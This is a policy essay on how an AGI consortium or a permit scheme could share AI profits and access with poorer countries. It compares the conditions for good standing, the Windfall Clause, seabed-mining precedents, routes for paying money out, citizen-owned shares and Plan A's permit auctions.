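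An experiment in Nigeria had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. The pupils' test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a lot for six weeks. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the teachers, the computers and the extra time. A consortium that supplied only the chatbot shouldn't expect the same result.

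Dennis and colleagues note that AI has also helped more with computer work than with manual work, and in poor countries more people farm or trade in markets. AGI might change that by designing better seeds or cheaper machines, but farmers would still have to obtain them. Dennis and colleagues regard paying for basic digital infrastructure as promising and low-risk, and suggest that interested donors consider starting immediately. The infrastructure would also be useful even if AGI arrives late or never.

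### Wide access and misuse

The more people can use a powerful model, the more likely it is that someone will use it to commit fraud, break into computers or make weapons. A summary of the report by Dennis and colleagues describes access as relatively tractable to share, but only with careful controls on malicious use.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (University of Oxford, December 2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues try to include those controls from the beginning. They define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They also set out what developing countries need in place before they can benefit.

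Technology transfer and non-proliferation can conflict, so a consortium that cared about both could share money, finished products and API access generously while tightly restricting access to model weights and training methods.

Companies already restrict access to their strongest models. OpenAI requires some API customers to verify their identity with a government document. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by entities in countries where it doesn't offer its services, including China. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The partners it named were nearly all American.

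Each of these restrictions has a security rationale, but together they could unintentionally exclude poor countries. Around 800 million people have no official identity document, and a ministry in Malawi is unlikely to be on an American company's list of trusted partners. A consortium could let clinics, schools and local firms register on behalf of the people they serve. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also recommends mapping the harms that AI causes in local contexts, which would help the consortium recognise abuse that staff in California might miss.

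Price is a poor security control. Charging $50 a month instead of $6 would burden a nurse but wouldn't deter a well-funded criminal group. Free accounts make mass fraud cheaper, so they need usage limits. But the checks on dangerous requests should depend on what the user is trying to do and how well the consortium knows them, and should be the same in Lagos as in London.

Excluding poor countries also creates security risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares AI misuse with lapses in biosafety, which can start in a poor country and threaten rich ones. If attackers can use advanced AI to find weaknesses in hospital and banking software, the people who maintain that software need a model at least as good. Many of them work in countries that can't afford the full price.

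## Countries outside the consortium

A discount helps a country only if the consortium is willing to sell to it. Most countries would start outside the consortium. The consortium could keep the benefits for its members, share them with outsiders that meet certain conditions, or treat a share as owed to everyone.

Governments have the strongest reason to join and pay if only members receive the benefits. How harsh this is for other countries depends on the terms of entry. Few countries are shut out if any state can join by signing a safety treaty, but most are if a seat costs $10 billion. Excluded countries would also have little to lose by stealing the AGI's weights or building a rival.

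Conditional benefits give countries outside the consortium something to lose, but whoever decides which countries have met the conditions holds a lot of power. A universal share removes that power and protects people whose governments behave badly, but it gives governments no reward for behaving well.

### The terms of good standing

The Intelsat for AGI plan attaches conditions. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it gets:

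- part of the profit, through the 10% of the equity set aside for such countries;
- API access to the models that the consortium decides to open up;
- the right to trade for new products that AI has developed;
- a promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, which the draft doesn't define.

The plan's summary describes the API access as cheap, but the treaty text promises only that outsiders can buy it. Outsiders also can't buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, or anything better. But any government can join by buying equity and accepting the rules, and the draft sets no minimum purchase. A government that wants its own modern data centre might therefore do best to buy a tiny stake. At the founders' price, 0.01% of a trillion-dollar project would cost about $111 million.

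The conditions need better drafting. The one on cyberattacks has no start date, so a single past attack could disqualify a country permanently. Western governments have blamed China and Russia for many such attacks, so the clause, read literally, would exclude both, although Forethought particularly wants the arrangement to benefit countries that could steal the weights or join the race. It would make more sense to count only attacks made after the treaty takes effect, and to let offenders requalify eventually. The consortium can also change the training threshold, and this isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could apparently lower it by itself and put another country in breach.

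Deciding whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. The draft doesn't specify what happens if neither side gets two thirds. If countries keep their standing unless the consortium votes to remove it, the United States can protect a friendly country that breaks the rules. If countries need a vote to obtain standing, the United States can shut out one that has done nothing wrong. For a government on bad terms with the United States, which default applies may matter more than the conditions for good standing.

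Countries that lose their standing are "cut out of any AI-related trade". Once AGI does most intellectual work, that could include medicine it designed, wheat it helped breed, or tractors from a factory it manages. A country of 20 million people that imports $3 billion of goods a year would receive about $380 million from the reserve in a year when the consortium made $1 trillion. If half of its imports counted as AI-related, exclusion would block $1.5 billion of trade, about four times as much. For a poor country, the trade ban is therefore the larger penalty. If the drafters mean only chips and API access, they should specify that in the treaty, and they should exempt food and medicine in any case.

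### Paying for restraint

The strategic argument for sharing benefits is that it can persuade other countries to behave well. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a pact on this basis between the United States, its democratic allies and most other states willing to accept the terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. The states that gain most from AI would share its benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, using export controls and other means.

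Each commitment makes the others easier to accept. The shared benefits compensate states for the cost of regulation, and the export controls prevent outsiders from undercutting states that regulate. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software. This threat is serious because the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The threat would weaken if China built its own supply chain, which O'Keefe acknowledges is possible.

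Under Chips for Peace, companies would still build the models, with no joint AGI project. O'Keefe thinks the pact would probably work best that way, because governments may be reluctant to regulate systems they are developing themselves. A consortium could face the same problem, since its members would own the project they were supposed to regulate.

The United States has already sorted countries into tiers with different access to its AI chips, under a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that any replacement should keep some form of tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Under such a policy, a country's access would depend on its usefulness to American foreign policy as well as on how safely it handled AI.

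The Intelsat for AGI reserve would not persuade China to close its leading laboratories. China would get just under $9 billion from a trillion-dollar profit, which is less than 0.05% of the size of its economy. The money is more likely to influence a country such as India, which could perhaps build a frontier programme but would find it expensive. India would get about the same amount as China and save the cost of the programme. If restraint were the reserve's only aim, the consortium would pay a few countries like India and ignore most of the others, so paying every country makes sense only if they also have some moral claim to the money.

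The choice of benefit matters too. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state collect chips and model weights and then break its promises. One precedent is Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

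### When a benefit becomes power

A share of control might persuade China to stop developing its own advanced AI if money won't. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which doesn't significantly alter the balance of power between giver and receiver, from power sharing, which does. Justen argues that power sharing should be an option for a state that gives up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. Without it, China might fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep everything, and might even attack American data centres to prevent that.

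The distinction is useful, but Justen admits that it is blurry, and several cases are hard to classify.

**Irrevocable income.** Justen counts ordinary payments as benefit sharing but thinks very lucrative, irrevocable ones start to look like power sharing. Size matters because a rival could spend the money on weapons or chips, and $100 billion a year would be roughly a third of China's military spending. Revocable payments can instead shift power to the consortium, which would have a great deal of influence over a poor government that relied on it for a fifth of its budget. A guaranteed income would leave that government free to disagree with the consortium. This is a reason to make payments to small, poor countries irrevocable, even if the consortium wants to be able to cut off a military rival.

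**Model weights.** Justen treats sharing frontier weights as sharing power. A country with few chips could do much less with them than China could, but the danger also depends on whether it might sell its copy or have it stolen. The weights of an older model, or of one that only identifies crop diseases, are closer to an ordinary benefit. Justen suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best.

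Justen warns that sharing missile defence systems could undermine deterrence. Although these systems look purely protective, a country that can stop its enemies from retaliating can attack them with less fear.

**A vote on deployment.** Most votes on deployment would give a country more power than a seat on an ethics working group but less than a veto, depending on how often they change the result. Suppose the 10% reserve in Intelsat for AGI carries votes, and the outsiders cast them together. When the United States and its eight allies agree, they have 67%, which is enough for the required two-thirds. If an ally with 2% dissents, the others have 65%, and the outsiders could supply the missing 1.7 points, as could countries that had bought shares. The outsiders would therefore have some power together, although Tuvalu's own 0.03% would almost never change the result.

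A benefit can be judged partly by how far it lets the recipient act against the giver's wishes and how far it lets the giver control the recipient. API access gives the recipient little independence and the giver a lot of control, while frontier weights do the opposite. O'Keefe wants benefits that empower the recipient and are robust to its defection, but few benefits meet both criteria.

### Offers and threats

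Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main challenges for benefit sharing, because a powerful state could use benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its own interests. They add that a government that shares for geopolitical reasons may see this as a success, while anyone who hoped sharing would make countries more independent may see it as a failure.

Justen's case for strategic sharing implies the reply that all sides gain from these trades. The United States gets a safety commitment, its partner gets access, and neither would sign unless it expected to be better off. But this shows only that signing is better than refusing, which is also true of handing over a wallet at gunpoint. Suppose a country earns 10 from exporting office services. The consortium's AGI takes customers from it, cutting its earnings to 6, and the consortium then offers it 2 for good standing. The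 country gains 2 by accepting, but is still 2 worse off than if the consortium had never existed.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. The table applies both baselines to what a country loses if it isn't in good standing.

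| What the country loses | Is it worse off than without a consortium? | Is it worse off than it has a right to be? |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the profit | No | Yes, if everyone has a claim to a share |
| API access to new models | Only if the consortium has displaced its earlier suppliers | Yes, if it needs them for basic health care or schooling |
| AI-related trade | Yes, if it already buys or sells such goods | Yes for food and medicine, arguable for the rest |
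| The promise to respect its sovereignty | Yes, because it faces a new danger | Yes, because international law already forbids attacking it |

The last row is the most troubling. MacAskill surely doesn't mean that members may attack any country that trains a large model, but the draft lists the promise among the benefits that such a country would lose. The consortium would be asking other countries for something in return for doing what its members are already obliged to do.

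The content of the consortium's conditions also matters. A ban on unsupervised frontier training addresses a danger to other countries, while a demand for mining rights or a friendly vote at the UN would just exploit the recipient's weakness. Refusal also has to be a realistic choice. A country that can buy a slightly worse model elsewhere is freer to decline than it would be if the consortium had closed down every other supplier.

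A threat can be justified. Governments threaten people with prison for storing explosives without a permit, and few people object. If frontier training outside the consortium endangers everyone, sanctions against it may be justified too, though the argument is less convincing from states doing the same training. It also doesn't justify conditions unrelated to safety.

The consortium could address much of the objection by making the sovereignty promise and trade in necessities unconditional, while keeping conditions on profit, discounts and the newest models. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, because the countries that most need imported medicine are mostly ones that couldn't build AGI anyway.

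### The seabed as common property

A consortium that went further and made the whole share unconditional would be following the example of deep-seabed law. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applied the principle of common heritage to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the convention requires the financial benefits of mining there to be shared equitably, without discrimination and with particular attention to developing countries. People's claim to a share doesn't depend on how their government behaves. However, the International Seabed Authority's draft formulas would divide the money only among its members, which are the parties to the convention.

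Under the original terms, the Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the convention's parties had to finance its first mine. Developing countries whose own mines suffered from the new competition would receive compensation. Industrial states objected, and the United States refused to sign.

To win over the industrial states, negotiators changed the terms in 1994. The new agreement removed the duty to finance the mine and the compulsory transfer of mining technology. Compensation now has to come from a special fund, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021). The Authority can finance that fund only from voluntary contributions and from what is left of mining companies' payments after it has covered its own expenses. The agreement kept the principle of common heritage, but rich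 countries no longer had to pay for it out of their own budgets. Most industrial states joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

The International Seabed Authority still has no agreed way to share the money. In 2021 its finance committee reported that the choice of formula depends on whether states are dividing something they all own or redistributing wealth from rich to poor. The committee said it couldn't settle that question itself and asked the members for guidance. It also raised the idea of a fund for public goods such as deep-sea research, partly because splitting a small sum among so many countries might do little good. According to the Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*, members asked for more work on both the formulas and the fund.

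By July 2026 they had adopted neither. Costa Rica and several other countries wanted rules for sharing in place before mining begins, but there may not be much to share. At the same meeting, the campaign group Oceans North cited a study estimating that mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining. That is more than the Authority would earn, so full compensation for those losses would use up all its revenue. Nobody has received a payment in the 44 years since the convention was adopted, because nobody has yet mined the Area commercially.

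### When the leading state acts alone

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relies on a 1980 American law that lets the government license companies to mine there without the Authority's permission. The Authority's secretary-general had already warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States answers that it isn't a party to the convention.

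The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied under the 1980 law. In July 2026 American officials told the Authority that they had approved no applications. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), by the end of September the government had certified the company's exploration application, the first such step under Trump, and conservation groups had sued over it. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company announced on 9 November that it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, describes a separate matter,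 a $6 million bid for 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, where the common heritage principle doesn't apply.

The applications for international waters overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise, so they threaten an area meant to help developing countries take part in mining. Members condemned unilateral mining in July but couldn't agree even to ask the international tribunal for an opinion on its legal consequences. Greenpeace complained that The Metals Company's American application used data that its subsidiaries had gathered under contracts with the Authority. At the July meeting, the Authority extended one subsidiary's exploration contract while an inquiry into that subsidiary's compliance continued. An AGI consortium could face the same problem if its contractor learned how to build AGI at the members' expense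 and then continued under a purely American licence.

The 1994 concessions brought in most of the industrial world, but not the United States, the state that could most easily act alone. The members still hope it will join. They elected Italy to the Authority's council in July on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined.

AGI would be harder to treat as common property than seabed nodules. The nodules lie outside every country's borders, whereas half of the data centres in Forethought's plan would be in the United States, so the United States would have to accept a limit on what it does at home. A seabed miner also needs investors and buyers, and other countries can refuse to buy its metals. They could refuse to buy American AI services too, but that would hurt their own economies much more if those services were far better than the alternatives.

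None of this refutes the moral claim to a share, but it affects how large an unconditional share other countries can expect. A modest share seems more likely to last, because the leading state would save little by abandoning it. Half of the Intelsat for AGI reserve is divided by population, and that half could be unconditional, since the people it is for mostly don't decide whether their governments train AI. The other half, which is divided equally between countries, could depend on each country's conduct.

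### What poorer countries ask for

Lower-income governments have asked for money, access and a say, but the money they ask for is mostly meant to build something of their own. In the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion fund, with public, private and charitable capital, for AI on the continent. That July the BRICS countries called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. (BRICS includes China and Russia, so its statements don't speak only for the poor.)

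In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every state can take part. The Dialogue gives poorer countries a say, but no authority over any developer. The next month a White House adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi took note of a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources. At the summit, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for $3 billion for a fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. If a consortium made $1 trillion in a year, its 10% reserve would be $100 billion, more than thirty times that amount.

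Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, interpret the demands similarly. Countries of the "Global Majority", meaning most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, want to control AI for their own development and to be sovereign AI economies. Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that "sharing" may reproduce dependence, and point out that earlier promises to share the benefits of genetic resources and outer space did little to shift power. American policy advice sometimes has the opposite aim. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended helping other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own.

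The good-standing terms would give these countries money and some access, but very little control. Some could bargain for more. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, could demand both frontier models and the means to develop such systems locally. Smaller countries would have to negotiate as a bloc. They could sensibly start with the restriction on chips, because it could stop the fund proposed in Kigali from equipping African data centres with anything newer than chips from 2022.

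## Paying the money out

Even with a better agreement on percentages, the consortium still has to decide how much of each year's profit to pay out, and whether to send it to finance ministries, an international fund or directly to people.

### How much leaves the accounts

The Intelsat for AGI reserve receives a flat 10% of the profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes a share that rises with profit. Well before it had a serious prospect of huge profits, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profit above a threshold. The threshold is set as a share of world output, so the clause applies only to profits that are large relative to the world economy.

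The table applies their illustrative rates to a company that makes $2.2 trillion in a year when world output is $110 trillion.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Company's profit in that slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $110bn | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $990bn | 1% | $9.9bn |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1tn | 20% | $220bn |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | $0 |

The company pays about $230 billion, or $28 for each person alive. This is a little over 10% of its profit. It always keeps at least half of any extra dollar it earns, so it never gains by earning less.

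The promise is cheap when a company signs it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, though discounting at their stated rate of 10% a year gives about $1 billion. By comparison, the most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million. They argue that American courts would judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion.

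A consortium could write a similar scale into its treaty and make the payment before distributing anything to investors, who would have known the terms when they invested. But the rates would need to be higher. On a profit of $1 trillion, these rates yield only $8.9 billion, less than a tenth of what the 10% reserve provides. Charging 20% on everything above 0.1% of world output would yield $178 billion.

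The thresholds also rise with world output, so if the project makes the world richer, as intended, the payment on a given profit will shrink. If AGI raised world output tenfold, the payment on a profit of $2.2 trillion would fall from $230 billion to $11 billion. The treaty could avoid this by fixing the thresholds in the year of signing and adjusting them only for inflation.

The treaty also has to define profit. Yelizarova points out in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits. They could also split up, since 22 companies making $100 billion each would owe nothing under the clause. The treaty should therefore add together the profits that the consortium, its contractor and its licensees make from AGI. Reinvestment is harder to deal with. If every training run costs $1 trillion, the members could spend the whole surplus on the next model each year and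 leave nothing to share.

A charge on revenue or electricity would be harder to avoid than one on profit. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti observes that the Windfall Clause has mostly gone unused, and suggests starting with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on large AI data centres. At $3, a data centre that draws a gigawatt all year would pay about $26 million. That is very little money, but an electricity meter is harder to manipulate than a profit figure.

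### Four routes to a person

If a country of 20 million people gets $380 million from the reserve, that is $19 per resident. The consortium could deliver the money in four ways.

| Route | Risk of capture | Cost | Recipient's control | Effect on sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to governments | High where nobody checks the budget | Very low | Residents depend on their government's choices | Strengthens the government |
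| Grants from an international fund | Moderate, mainly by donors, staff and well-connected applicants | Moderate, for applications and audits | The fund's board chooses among proposals | Weakens the government unless it helps to choose |
| Direct payments to individuals | Lower, but with some local fraud and false names | High for small sums, low for large ones | Full control of the cash, none of its source | Bypasses the government, which can still tax or block the money |
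| Shares held by or for individuals | High if people can sell early or fund managers are dishonest | High at first, then similar to direct payments | Income, plus some influence if the shares carry votes | Bypasses the government unless a national fund holds the shares |

Paying the government takes one bank transfer, and an elected government can decide whether its people most need teachers, roads or lower taxes. But some of the money may be diverted. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers studied World Bank payments to 22 countries that depend heavily on aid, and found that when the payments arrived, deposits in offshore havens rose by an amount equal to about 7.5% of the aid. At that rate, the country in the example would lose $28 million a year.

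Local officials can also divert money before it reaches the people it is meant for. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that Ugandan schools in the early 1990s received only 13% of a grant meant for them, because local officials kept most of it or used it for something else. The government then began publishing the amounts in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were getting more than 80%. Other reforms happened in the same years, so publicity may not explain all of the increase, but a consortium could publish every payment at almost no cost.

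Governments could also raise some money themselves. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose surcharges on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Suppose the consortium charges people in a poor country $6 a month, the most they are willing to pay, and their government adds a surcharge of 60 cents. To keep these customers, the consortium has to cut its price to $5.40, so the tax comes out of its profit. If it were already selling at running cost, the customers would pay the tax themselves.

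A grant-making fund suits things that people can't buy individually, such as power lines. One person's $19 wouldn't build a line, but $380 million would pay for quite a few. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a possible model. It divides its 20 board votes equally between donors and a group of recipient countries, charities and affected communities, so donors can't outvote the others. But its applicants have to write proposals and account for the money, which favours places that already have good administrators. A consortium's fund would also need strict rules against spending its grants on the consortium's own services, or the members would get much of the money back as sales.

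Direct payments let recipients choose how to spend the money. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, partly because recipients spent money at their neighbours' businesses. Prices hardly rose. A payment of $19 a year is far smaller, and if it were paid monthly, a 50-cent transfer fee would use up almost a third of each $1.58 instalment. About 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile money account, so somebody would have to open accounts for them or deliver cash.

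Yelizarova suggests beginning with the poorest communities and widening the scheme as the money grows. If the consortium divided the whole $100 billion reserve among the poorest tenth of humanity, each person would get about $120 a year, which is more than a tenth of what most of them live on. The consortium would need reasonably good information about who is poor, as well as the cooperation of governments. Some governments might refuse to let a foreign body keep a register of their citizens, and others might cut their own spending on the people the consortium paid.

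### Shares that people can't sell

The fourth route would make each person an owner by dividing the reserved 10% of the consortium's equity equally among everyone alive. At the price the founders pay, each person's shares would be worth about $13. If the consortium later made $1 trillion a year, those shares would pay about $12 a year. An offer of $20 for the shares before the technology worked would look generous to someone living on $3 a day, but the broker who made it would recover the money in under two years of these payments.

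Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova writes that most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold cheaply to brokers, and a few oligarchs ended up owning the companies. She thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it ran large public education campaigns and had a more stable economy. But she overrates the Czech scheme, because citizens handed most of their vouchers to investment funds, and the managers of several funds stripped out the assets. Education can help people avoid a bad sale, but it can't protect them after they have trusted a dishonest manager with their vouchers.

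A consortium could instead give each person a share that nobody can sell, borrow against or inherit. The share would begin at birth and end at death, because otherwise children born later would own nothing unless their parents left them something. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects these payments. The tribe holds children's money in trust until adulthood and often requires training in personal finance before paying it out. Alaskans typically get $1,000 to $2,000 a year from the state's oil fund, but they own no part of the fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is short.

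A share that nobody can sell is close to a guaranteed cash payment. The main difference is that the share may give its holder some control over the business that produces the income.

### Control over the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, rank redistribution schemes by that kind of control. From least to most, they are:

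- **Philanthropy.** The owners of the machines choose to give money away.
- **Universal basic income.** The state pays everyone cash. Citizens own nothing, but they can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The state owns shares on its citizens' behalf. It can vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad.
- **Universal basic capital.** Each person owns shares and can vote without going through the state.
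- **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Each person can also direct, shut down or even destroy some of the equipment.

The ranking isn't strict. Trammell and Ho note that an active, democratically run fund might influence companies more than millions of scattered shareholders could.

Control matters because a government might eventually stop paying its citizens once machines do most of the work and it no longer needs their labour. Workers can strike if a government ignores them, but people who live on a state payment have nothing to withhold. Trammell and Ho say this worry may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports many people whose work employers don't value, especially the elderly.

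Pensioners, however, can vote in the country that pays them. A Malawian who received cash from an AGI consortium could not vote in the countries that owned it, so her basic income would be little more secure than philanthropy. Rich countries' records on foreign aid suggest this matters. The argument for giving people capital instead of cash is therefore stronger across borders than within one country.

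Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to give people capital even though they could buy shares with cash: many people would save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership may give the rich too much power over everyone else, and a large fund can invest and vote more efficiently than individuals can. The third reason is decisive when a holding is worth $13, because that is too little to justify the time needed to study how to vote it. National or regional funds could hold the shares for people, vote them as a block and pass on the dividends. Someone would then need to monitor the funds' managers, but 10% of the votes in one block could occasionally decide a major question.

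Intelsat for AGI proposes kill switches for the founding members' leaders. They would protect a Dutch prime minister from being cut out of the project, but they would not directly help a Dutch citizen, and they would help a Malawian even less.

### Funds for one country's citizens

Several proposals in 2026 would give only the American public a stake in AI companies. In April, OpenAI suggested a national fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would invest in AI and other businesses and distribute the returns to American citizens (The Next Web, 2026).

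Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, creating a fund of nearly $7 trillion under an independent commission, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reported that an initial 5% dividend would pay everyone in the United States about $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, but these payments would use the whole 5%, or $350 billion, so the housing and health care that the fund is also meant to support would need more money.

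Divided among everyone alive, the same $350 billion would come to $42 each. According to Zuckerman's summary in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Sanders argues that Americans deserve a share because AI is built on the work of creators in the US and the rest of the world. This reasoning gives no clear ground for stopping at the border, since a Nigerian novelist whose books are in the training data has the same claim and would get nothing. Even the most radical American proposal leaves out about 96% of humanity, which is a problem for anyone relying on national funds to share the benefits of AGI.

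The bill's fund could also run short of cash for its payments. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits. A fund that had to pay out 5% a year would therefore have to sell shares, and it would lose the votes attached to them, which the commission is supposed to use in the public interest. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, about half would be gone after 14 years. The members of a consortium could avoid this by requiring regular dividends in the treaty, but that would leave less money for the next training run.

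Zuckerman worries that a state with a stake in AI companies may protect them from regulation and competition. Sharing the dividends worldwide could give other governments the same incentive. A government that relied on AGI income for a tenth of its budget would be reluctant to vote to pause a profitable model.

### Plan A

One recent plan would pay people abroad as well as Americans, without a consortium. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a scenario. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Existing companies keep building AI but must publish their research, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to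 change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

Plan A is nearly the opposite of a consortium. Forethought would use a monopoly to gain time, while Plan A relies on inspections and limits on computing power. Plan A argues that a monopoly is itself dangerous, because a few people could end up commanding an enormous workforce of AI systems that nobody else could match. Both proposals are meant to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence.

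With dozens of competing companies, there is no single profit to divide, and many of the companies' profits might stay below the Windfall Clause's thresholds. Plan A raises its money from permits instead. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments limit how fast the stock of AI computing power and robots can grow, and auction the right to add more. Suppose a data centre costs $20 million a year to build and run, but earns $100 million because computing power is scarce. Companies will bid up to $80 million a year for a permit. Without an auction, they would keep that money as profit.

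Permits avoid much of the trouble of defining profit, since inspectors only have to count chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the project, estimates that about 98.5% of existing chips would be located. But the $80 million ultimately comes from customers, many of them abroad. An accounting firm in Nairobi that rents American AI would help pay for the American dividend.

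Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that most of the permit money would go to American adults, who would get $45,000 each in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. (Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.) The American government would also pay about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 each a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. These payments would exclude China, which would have its own AI boom.

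An American would thus receive 100 times as much as a foreigner. With roughly 270 million American adults, people abroad would get about 13% of the total in 2035, close to the 10% that Intelsat for AGI reserves. This is still a remarkable offer if judged by need, because even $1,200 a year is above the extreme poverty line of $3 a day, though it looks much worse to anyone who starts from equal shares.

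The sums depend on extraordinary growth. The foreign payments alone would cost $40 trillion in 2035, more than a third of current world output. If permits raised only a thousandth of what the plan expects that year, an American would get $1,000 and a foreigner $10. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032 or that permits could pay for such a dividend. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that he doesn't engage with its authors' detailed case for explosive growth. It also rejects his description of the plan as de facto nationalisation, because private companies would still build the models.

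Foreigners would also depend on American goodwill. Astral Codex Ten says that other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but calls this deal "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. Equity in a consortium would at least give them something they own.

The treaty could instead give poorer countries a fixed fraction of each year's permits, rather than a fraction of the auction money. A government could then sell its permits to American or Chinese companies and pay the proceeds to its people, or keep some and build its own data centres, which many of these governments have been asking for.

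## Enforcing the sharing rules

A country's share of the permits, or of a consortium's profit, is worth only what somebody can measure and collect. Permits are fairly easy to count, but profit is harder to measure because the consortium and its contractor keep the accounts themselves.

### How profit disappears

Suppose a consortium sells $1,000 billion of AGI services in a year. It rents data centres from a company affiliated with its contractor at their true cost of $400 billion, and spends another $100 billion on everything else. The profit is $500 billion, and 10% of it goes to a reserve for other countries. Each row of the table adds one change to the rows above it.

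| Change | Profit | Reserve, at 10% of profit | Reserve, at 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| The affiliate raises its rent by $150bn | $350bn | $35bn | $50bn |
| The host government charges $100bn for guarding the data centres | $250bn | $25bn | $50bn |
| The consortium spends $250bn on its next training run and deducts it at once | $0 | $0 | $50bn |

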